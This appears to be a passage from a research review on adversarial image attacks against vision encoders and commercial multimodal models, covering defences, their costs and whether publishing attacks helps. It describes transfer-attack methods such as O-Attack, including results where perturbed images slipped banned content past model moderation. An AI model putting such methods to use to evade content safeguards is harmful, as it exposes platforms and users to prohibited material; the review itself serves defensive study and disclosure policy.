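TeCoA reduces performance on unaltered images far more than FARE does, which would be expected if its features have moved away from those LLaVA was trained on. The loss is greatest where small details matter. On questions about text in the picture, accuracy without an attack fell from 45.3% with the original encoder to 26.4% with FARE and 25.2% with DAFT. An encoder trained to ignore small changes in pixels may have difficulty preserving the fine strokes of lettering, although the study didn't test this.

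### Other kinds of change

These encoders were all trained on perturbations with a limit on how much each pixel value can change. An attacker can choose a different limit. An ℓ2 limit, for example, allows large changes to some pixels if the others hardly change. An adversarial patch changes only one small area of the image, like a sticker on a road sign, but can put anything there. A patch can change a pixel value by up to 255, while an encoder hardened at 4/255 was trained only on changes of up to 4.

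In their study of X-Transfer, Huang and colleagues tested universal perturbations of these kinds and reported that adversarial training is not robust to them. A hardened encoder thus protects its owner against only one family of changes. A developer could add patches to the training attacks, but this would take more computation and still cover only the kinds of change that somebody had thought of.

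### Detecting altered images without retraining

Another option is to leave the encoder unchanged and reject suspicious images before they reach it. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes A4D, a detector that does this for any classifier using an unmodified CLIP model. A4D relies on the fact that adversarial changes, even ones people can't see, shift CLIP's features in a fairly consistent direction.

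1. Write ten sentences about damaged images, such as "An image with corrupted pixels".
2. Measure the similarity of 200 unaltered images to each sentence, and rescale each sentence's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Find the single direction v along which these sets of ten scores vary most.
4. For a new image, rescale its ten similarities in the same way to get a list u, and use u · v as the suspicion score.

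The detector does not use the classifier's weights, and it takes about 9 milliseconds per image on one consumer graphics card. For attacks on four classifiers with a perturbation budget of 8/255, AUROC ranged from 83% to almost 100% for FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and a similar iterative attack, and from 94% to 98% for the Square Attack. It was only 63% to 86% for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Their perturbations tend to follow the edges of objects, while those of the other attacks are closer to random noise, which is easier to detect with CLIP.

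The wording of the sentences matters a great deal. "An image with noise" worked, but "A noisy image" was useless for every attack. Krakover and colleagues chose the sentences by hand based on their performance on a validation set, so the detector is less independent of known attacks than "zero-shot" implies.

Unlike Vashagh and Razavi-Far, they report no test against an attacker who knows about the detector. CLIP's weights and the ten sentences are public, and the suspicion score is a simple function of CLIP's features, so such an attacker could compute the score's gradient and lower the score while fooling the classifier. A4D's results also come from attacks on separate classifiers, so they don't show how well it would work when the target is CLIP itself.

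### Who can afford each defence

The defences differ in who has to do the work and how often.

| Defence | Work required | Reported effort | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubDef | Train a whole model for one task and keep it secret | About half the time of adversarial training | An owner with labelled data and computing power |
| FARE, TeCoA and successors | Fine-tune the encoder once and publish it | One or two A100 graphics cards for AdvFLYP and DAFT | The maker, or any well-equipped laboratory |
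| A4D | Collect 200 ordinary images and run CLIP on each upload | 9 milliseconds per image | Almost any user |

PubDef saves training time by making the attacked images in advance. If one pass of adversarial training over the data takes time T, then N passes take NT, while PubDef takes about 16T + 0.2NT. For 50 passes, that is 26T instead of 50T. The 16T is spent once, on preparing four altered copies of each image with each of four surrogates. Preparing only one copy per surrogate reduces the total to 14T by the same formula, and lowers robustness by at most half a point. These estimates assume one randomly drawn attack per step, and the weighting that gave the best ImageNet result is slower.

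Hardening an encoder takes far less data and compute than training one. AdvFLYP used a million image-text pairs, 0.25% of the number OpenAI collected for CLIP, and QT-AFT needed two passes over ImageNet plus the time to write the captions. Each encoder has to be hardened only once, and everyone who builds on it can then download the result. A small company that cannot afford adversarial training can use a hardened encoder without training anything except perhaps a new head.

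These defences reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Raff and colleagues' formula for the break-even share of attacked images assumed that a robust model is as accurate under attack as on ordinary images. If its accuracy under attack is only r percent and hardening lowers ordinary accuracy by z points, the break-even share becomes z/(z + r) when all errors are equally harmful. That share is about 3% for PubDef on ImageNet, 14% for AdvFLYP at 1/255 and 33% for DAFT at 2/255. Few services receive that many adversarial images. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share for DAFT falls to about one image in 200.

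## Does early disclosure make later models more robust?

Researchers who publish attacks on pretrained vision models often say they do it to make later models safer. Inkawhich and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory wrote, "The more holes we find now, the more robust future models will be." They hoped their results would persuade developers to take robustness seriously and would warn users how easy current models were to fool.

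Pulfer and colleagues argue that sharing their findings should speed up work on defences, and that the risk is limited because resizing or flipping an image can undo the attack. The second argument is weak, because the team released its code and anyone can add random resizing to the attack.

The X-Transfer team similarly judged that the benefits of publication far outweigh the risks, and released its ready-made perturbations so that others could design defences before CLIP spreads to safety-critical systems.

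None of these teams tested the claim. It holds only if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, model makers respond to the publication, and their fixes also stop attacks that nobody has published yet. The fixes must also prevent more harm than misuse causes before they arrive.

### A formula for the expected harm

Suppose that attackers who know about a flaw cause harm H per year. Current models stay in use for T₁ years, and later models then replace them for T₂ years. Let r be the chance that attackers find the flaw by themselves, a the chance that makers act on a published flaw, and c the share of the harm that their fix prevents in later models. If the researchers keep the flaw secret, the expected harm is:

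$$E_{\text{secret}} = r\,H\,(T_1 + T_2)$$

If they publish it, attackers certainly know about it, but later models may be better protected:

$$E_{\text{publish}} = H\,T_1 + (1 - a c)\,H\,T_2$$

Publishing leads to less harm when:

$$a\,c\,T_2 > (1 - r)(T_1 + T_2)$$

The left side is the years' worth of harm that the fix prevents, and the right side is the years' worth that secrecy would have prevented. The table uses invented figures. The first row uses H = 10, T₁ = 2, T₂ = 4, r = 0.8, a = 0.5 and c = 0.6, and each of the other rows changes one of these values.

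| Change | Harm if secret | Harm if published |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 |
| Rediscovery more likely (r = 0.95) | 57 | 48 |
| Rediscovery less likely (r = 0.5) | 30 | 48 |
| Makers less likely to act (a = 0.2) | 48 | 55 |
| Fix covers more attacks (c = 0.9) | 48 | 42 |
| Current models last longer (T₁ = 4) | 64 | 68 |

The formula assumes that attackers who rediscover a flaw do so immediately, which favours publication. It also ignores users who stop relying on a flawed model once they hear about the flaw, and this omission favours withholding. Most importantly, it ignores the new attackers that publication can create. For example, people who could never have invented the X-Transfer attack can easily use its ready-made perturbations. If publication raised H by half, the harm in the first row would be 72, and publishing would be worse even if rediscovery were certain.

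### Whether attackers would find the flaw anyway

Computer security researchers had the same argument about software two decades ago. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla questioned whether finding and fixing holes leaves fewer for attackers. In an email discussion of the paper, Rescorla (2004) argued that a bug does no harm while its finder keeps quiet, because attackers must either find it themselves or learn of it from a disclosure.

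The critics focused on rediscovery. Cramer (2004) objected to Rescorla's assumption that most bugs have a close to zero chance of being rediscovered, which Rescorla based on programs containing very many bugs and people having found only a few. Thor Lancelot Simon said that in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the question was open and had not been studied enough.

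Adversarial examples are a case of near-simultaneous discovery. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described them for deep networks, and *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* presented gradient attacks on other classifiers.

Recent attacks on commercial models also resemble one another. PRAF-Attack matches features from the middle layers of its surrogates as well as the last. A few months later, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented O-Attack, which matches features from many of the later layers. But these teams read one another's papers, so the resemblance may mean only that published ideas spread quickly. It doesn't show that a criminal who reads no papers would have had the same idea.

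### AI tools that find the same bugs

Much better evidence on rediscovery now comes from the Linux kernel, where people use AI models to search for security bugs. In a message that Willison (2026) reposted in April, Willy Tarreau, who helps run the kernel's security list, wrote that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By early 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, two people using possibly different tools reported the same bug, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

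Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another kernel maintainer, saw different groups report the same bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In May, according to Tom's Hardware, Linus Torvalds called the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" and blamed people who run the same AI tools on the same code. The number of vulnerabilities fixed in each kernel release has risen from roughly 500 to nearly 2,000 (TechSpot, 2026).

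The kernel's documentation now says to treat bugs found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find the same bug at once, often on the same day. Counts of these rediscoveries include only people who report what they find. Criminals with the same tools would not report theirs, so the true rate is probably higher.

Attacks on public encoders may be at least as easy to rediscover as kernel bugs. Everyone can download the same weights, and a program can check whether a change to an image moved its features, so an AI agent could try many variations of an attack without a person judging each one. But a transfer attack is one of many possible methods, whereas a kernel bug is a mistake in a specific line of code. Success on a surrogate also doesn't reliably predict success on the target. The kernel reports therefore support a higher value of r for encoders, but they don't show how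 much higher.

If r is close to 1, secrecy protects almost nobody. AI tools would also make published attack code less of an advantage, since an attacker could ask a model to write the code from a general description. Encoder developers can use the same tools to search their own models for flaws before release, and they wouldn't need a publication to learn about the ones they find.

### Whether repairs use up the supply of flaws

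Rescorla also questioned whether fixing holes makes a program safer. If a program contains so many holes that fixing one barely changes the total, attackers will find another. The paper's data could not rule out that people keep finding holes in a program at the same rate for years.

Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. They followed fifteen versions over seven and a half years. Of the reported vulnerabilities, 62% had been in the code from the start of the study. The rate at which people reported these old vulnerabilities fell, but slowly, and the typical one survived at least 2.6 years after the study began.

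In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure, but today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. The improvement seems to come largely from old code that people have long been searching for flaws and repairing.

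Disclosure can also change how much effort people put into looking for flaws. After the Heartbleed bug became public in 2014, monthly changes to OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained it, tripled by the end of 2016, and developers found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. A low count of known flaws before a disclosure may only mean that few people were looking. Similarly, a new encoder with no published attacks has usually just had less attention than CLIP.

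Evidence from software supports disclosure only for systems that developers can repair as they repair software, and pretrained encoders differ from OpenBSD in several ways.

Nobody can recall a downloaded model. A software project can send its users a patch, which many programs install automatically, but someone who hardens CLIP can only publish new weights and hope that owners switch. Each owner who switches then has to check that the old head still works. The original weights also remain useful to attackers after a hardened version is released. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, and O-Attack still uses two of its encoders as surrogates.

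Hardening an encoder also always lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, whereas a good software patch removes the bug and leaves the program's normal behaviour alone. The DAFT version of CLIP lost 19 points of accuracy on ordinary images and still got most attacked images wrong. In practice, software patches have problems too, since about 7% of security patches fail to remove the whole problem and nearly 5% cause new ones.

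Finally, a new encoder usually starts from fresh weights, so better training methods carry over from the old one but repairs do not. Repairs accumulate in old code because much of it is kept from version to version. In OpenBSD, for example, 61% of the lines had not changed since before the first version studied. The closest comparison to a new encoder in software is new code, where Shi and colleagues found no reliable improvement.

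Closed commercial services are easier to repair because the company controls the only copy of the model. It can filter uploads, replace the encoder or withdraw the model the same day, without asking its customers to do anything.

### What model makers have done

Inkawhich and colleagues doubted that defences would spread. They noted that adversarial training methods for CLIP lower ordinary accuracy, take considerable computing power and do not extend easily to models without a text encoder, such as DINOv2. (FARE, which needs no text, appeared the following year.) They wrote that the average user probably would not adopt such methods unless the major providers did, which is a strong condition to attach to a claim about future models.

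The 2025 release papers for three of the main public encoders, SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and SAM 3, do not present resistance to adversarial perturbations as a benchmark, although attacks on the predecessors of all three were already public. The SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 papers do test how well the models handle unusual photographs, for example with ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and against odd backgrounds. SAM 3, the successor to Segment Anything, comes with a large benchmark for finding every object that matches a phrase. Makers could test adversarial robustness internally, but users who choose an encoder from these papers have no figures for it to compare.

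Some laboratories do use published attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), OpenAI tested its o1 models on several kinds of attack. One test used Attack-Bard, a set of altered images that academics had published in 2023 after using it against Google's Bard chatbot. Their disclosure gave OpenAI a ready-made test, as they would have wanted. The models generally resisted these images better when they reasoned for longer.

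The result has not held for newer attacks. Nie and colleagues tried O-Attack on GPT-5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort, and high effort raised the attack's success rate from 64% to 70%. An old attack set can therefore make a defence look better than it is. The two tests also measured different things, because Attack-Bard succeeds if the model's description is wrong, while O-Attack succeeds only if the model describes a chosen scene.

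Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI's commercial models became harder to fool while Anthropic's mostly became easier to fool, even though both companies could read the same attack papers. Publication alone therefore doesn't produce robustness. Something else differed between the companies, such as how much they cared about this threat or how they happened to process images.

### Whether a fix covers the next attack

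M-Attack (March 2025) and O-Attack (2026) provide a good test of whether resistance to one attack extends to others. Both use the same three public CLIP encoders as surrogates and the same perturbation budget of 16/255, so the later attack has no advantage in either.

O-Attack differs in what it asks the surrogates to agree on. M-Attack matches only the features from each surrogate's last layer. O-Attack matches features from the last 15 image layers of the largest surrogate and the last four of the two smaller ones, and it uses written descriptions of both pictures as well. During the attack it also switches off random parts of the surrogates, so that the perturbation can't depend on any one of them. The image part of its objective is:

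$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \hat{\mu}(\delta) - \lambda\,\hat{\sigma}^2(\delta)$$

μ̂ is the average similarity to the target picture over all surrogates and crops, σ̂² is the variance of those similarities, and λ sets how much the variance counts. Suppose one perturbation scores 0.6 on each of two surrogates and another scores 0.9 and 0.3. The averages are equal, but the attack ranks the first higher because a perturbation that works equally well on every surrogate is more likely to work on an unknown model.

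The table shows success rates in percent on 1,000 pairs of images, with the stricter similarity threshold of 0.5.

| Target | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 46.5 | 43.5 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
| Average of ten commercial models | 36.2 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 77.1 |

GPT-5.4 appears much safer than Claude 4.6 when tested with M-Attack, but the difference nearly disappears with O-Attack. Whatever made GPT-5.4 resist the older attack gave little protection against a better method that used the same surrogates. A falling success rate for a known attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is more robust. The result doesn't show that a deliberate repair would fail, since OpenAI may never have tried to fix this weakness.

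The pattern varies across models. Seed 2.0, the most resistant of the 24 models tested, limited M-Attack to 12.6% and O-Attack to 49.2%. Nie and colleagues do not explain its large remaining advantage over the other models.

PubDef provides the strongest evidence that fixes can extend to new attacks, but the attacks in its main test all came from the same small group of algorithms and public models. In the formula, c may be high for small variations on a known attack and low for attacks based on a new idea.

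### Slow progress on a fixed problem

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began in 2020, is the longest consistent record of progress. It ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. In 2017, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy at that budget under a slightly weaker test. The leaderboard's best models reached about 60% with methods from 2019, 66% in 2020, 71% in 2023 and 75% in 2024.

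That is a gain of about 29 points in seven years, or four points a year, which is real progress in a field where researchers published every attack. But undefended networks classify well over 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the dataset contains only 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. The attacks also had to keep each pixel value within 8/255 of the original, a limit that attackers outside a laboratory don't have to follow.

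The evidence does not show how much of the gain is due to disclosure. Many of the improvements came from larger networks and from training on millions of additional images, including some made by image generators. Researchers would probably have tried both even if no further attacks had been published. Published attacks contributed in a different way, by keeping researchers from overestimating robustness.

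*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress on newer problems is harder to make and to measure. Researchers agree on what counts as a small-perturbation attack on CIFAR-10 and can measure its success exactly, yet they still haven't solved the problem after a decade. With chatbots, they disagree about what counts as harmful behaviour, they often can't compute gradients, and a company can change the model between two tests.

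Tests on commercial vision models have the same problem, because the threshold, the judge and the sample all affect the result. Unless researchers can tell whether a model has become more robust, they can't know whether disclosure helped.

### Attacks as tests of defences

The strongest argument for publishing attacks is that defences often fail when someone else tests them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on gradient masking. For example, a defence might add a processing step with no useful gradient, so the attacker can't calculate which way to change the pixels. The team replaced such steps with smooth approximations or averaged over random ones, and broke six of the defences completely and one partly.

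Reviewers had accepted all of these defences, and users might have relied on them. In 2020, AutoAttack turned this kind of checking into a standard procedure. When its developers ran it on more than 50 published models, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in every case but one, often by more than ten points.

A defence can still do well against one attack and poorly against another, as TGA-ZSR's results under PGD and AutoAttack show. Without public attacks such as AutoAttack, a model owner would see only the good PGD result and might choose TGA-ZSR over a defence that works.

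Nicholas Carlini, one of the three researchers who broke the 2018 defences, has argued for publishing quickly when nobody can patch a flaw, because delay protects no one and every week more people come to rely on something that doesn't work. This argument applies well to a defence that fails, because users can stop trusting it, but less well to an attack on an encoder that thousands of systems already contain, since many of their owners will never read the paper.

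This benefit also depends on the kind of attack research. When a test breaks a defence, developers learn which ideas to abandon. They learn little new from another attack that raises the success rate against an undefended encoder from 65% to 77%, unless it also reveals why the encoder fails. The number of vulnerabilities found is therefore a poor measure of what future models gain. Inkawhich and colleagues recognised part of this, and besides new attacks they asked for research on why perturbations transfer, how to train encoders that are robust to more than small pixel changes, and what users with little computing power could do.

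### When publication helps attackers more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe argue that whether publishing AI research reduces or increases misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders can make better use of it. Publication does more harm if attackers can easily apply the information and would not otherwise have had it. It does more good if defenders have the resources to look for a solution, a good solution exists, and it can reach everyone who needs it. They warn against copying the norms of computer security, where a patch usually solves the problem, because many weaknesses in AI systems have no such remedy.

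For pretrained encoders, most of these points count against publication. Attackers can apply a published method with little effort. O-Attack takes about 245 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card, and a faster version takes 86 seconds and still succeeds 71.7% of the time on six commercial models. Defenders have a partial solution, but it lowers accuracy and they can't deliver it to everyone. Only the first point, whether attackers would have had the information anyway, favours publication, mainly because AI tools make rediscovery more likely.

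The possible misuse is also becoming more specific. Nie and colleagues tested whether their perturbations could get banned pictures past automatic moderation. They asked two commercial models whether each picture contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of such pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. In one example, a model misidentified a violent picture as a decorated kitchen.

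An ordinary criminal might want to get banned pictures past a detector, unlike making a chatbot describe the wrong photograph, but the result isn't yet evidence that anyone has done so. People who post banned pictures can also crop, blur or cover parts of them, and a platform may use several detectors along with user reports. Nie and colleagues published their code, and the main text of their paper doesn't mention warning the companies beforehand. They hope the results will encourage more robust systems.

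### Publishing, warning or withholding

Researchers do not have to choose between secrecy and full publication. In coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in computer security, the finder tells the maker privately and allows a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing. The same formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. If only the makers learn of the flaw, the expected harm is:

$$E_{\text{notice}} = r\,H\,T_1 + r\,(1 - a c)\,H\,T_2$$

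With the invented figures in the table's first row, expected harm is 38.4 under private notice and 48 under either secrecy or publication. Private notice can't do worse than secrecy in this model, because attackers learn nothing new and makers might act. But makers may be slower to act without public pressure. If publication raised their chance of acting from 0.5 to 0.9, expected harm under publication would also be 38.4.

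Disclosure has led to defenses against some attacks on AI models. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues found a way to extract part of a commercial language model by sending it ordinary queries. They told the affected companies, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. Each company had to change only one service and didn't have to retrain its model.

A perturbation that transfers between models is harder to report. O-Attack worked on models from more than a dozen companies, and an attack on public CLIP weights could affect any system that contains them, but there is no list of those systems. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, March 2025) proposes three measures that would help: a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for outside researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared centre that passes each report to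 every company it might affect. Computer security already has similar centres. For public encoders, such a centre could also tell the sites that host the weights, which could then put a warning on the model's page.

Private disclosure works only if the flaw stays secret until the fix is ready. In one recent Linux case, the maintainers had agreed to keep a bug secret, but an outsider noticed the public code change, worked out its purpose and shared it. With AI tools finding the same bugs within days, a 90-day wait may mostly benefit attackers who already know about them. As a compromise, the kernel's maintainers ask people to report AI-found bugs publicly but withhold the program that demonstrates the bug, saying only that they have one. A team with a new attack on encoders could likewise publish its measurements and withhold its code and finished perturbations. That would stop people who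 can only run an existing program, but a skilled attacker could rebuild the attack from the paper.

Cryptography offers a recent example of almost complete withholding. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had first told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will not publish their methods. Two laboratories made such discoveries within months, which is another sign that secrecy may not last long.

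The statement gives the same justification as the attack papers on vision models, that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Here, though, defenders can act, because replacement standards based on different mathematics already exist. Both companies plan to move their own systems to them by the middle of 2027. Users can act on the warning without knowing how the attack works. An equally vague warning about CLIP would be nearly useless, because no replacement encoder is both robust and as accurate.

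Earlier in the year, the same company had published full details of other attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher and an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Neither attack affected any system in use. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whose comment Willison reposted, thought the timing was nearly ideal because standards bodies were still deciding which new schemes to adopt.

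Timing matters in the same way for encoders, because the maker can fix a flaw found before release with another round of training, but a flaw found later stays in every copy already downloaded. An attack paper on a public model comes too late for that model's users. It can help only the next model, and only if that model's maker reads the paper and decides to give up some accuracy for robustness. Outside researchers could do more good if they had access to an encoder before its release, when no attacker has the weights and publication can wait until the flaw is fixed.
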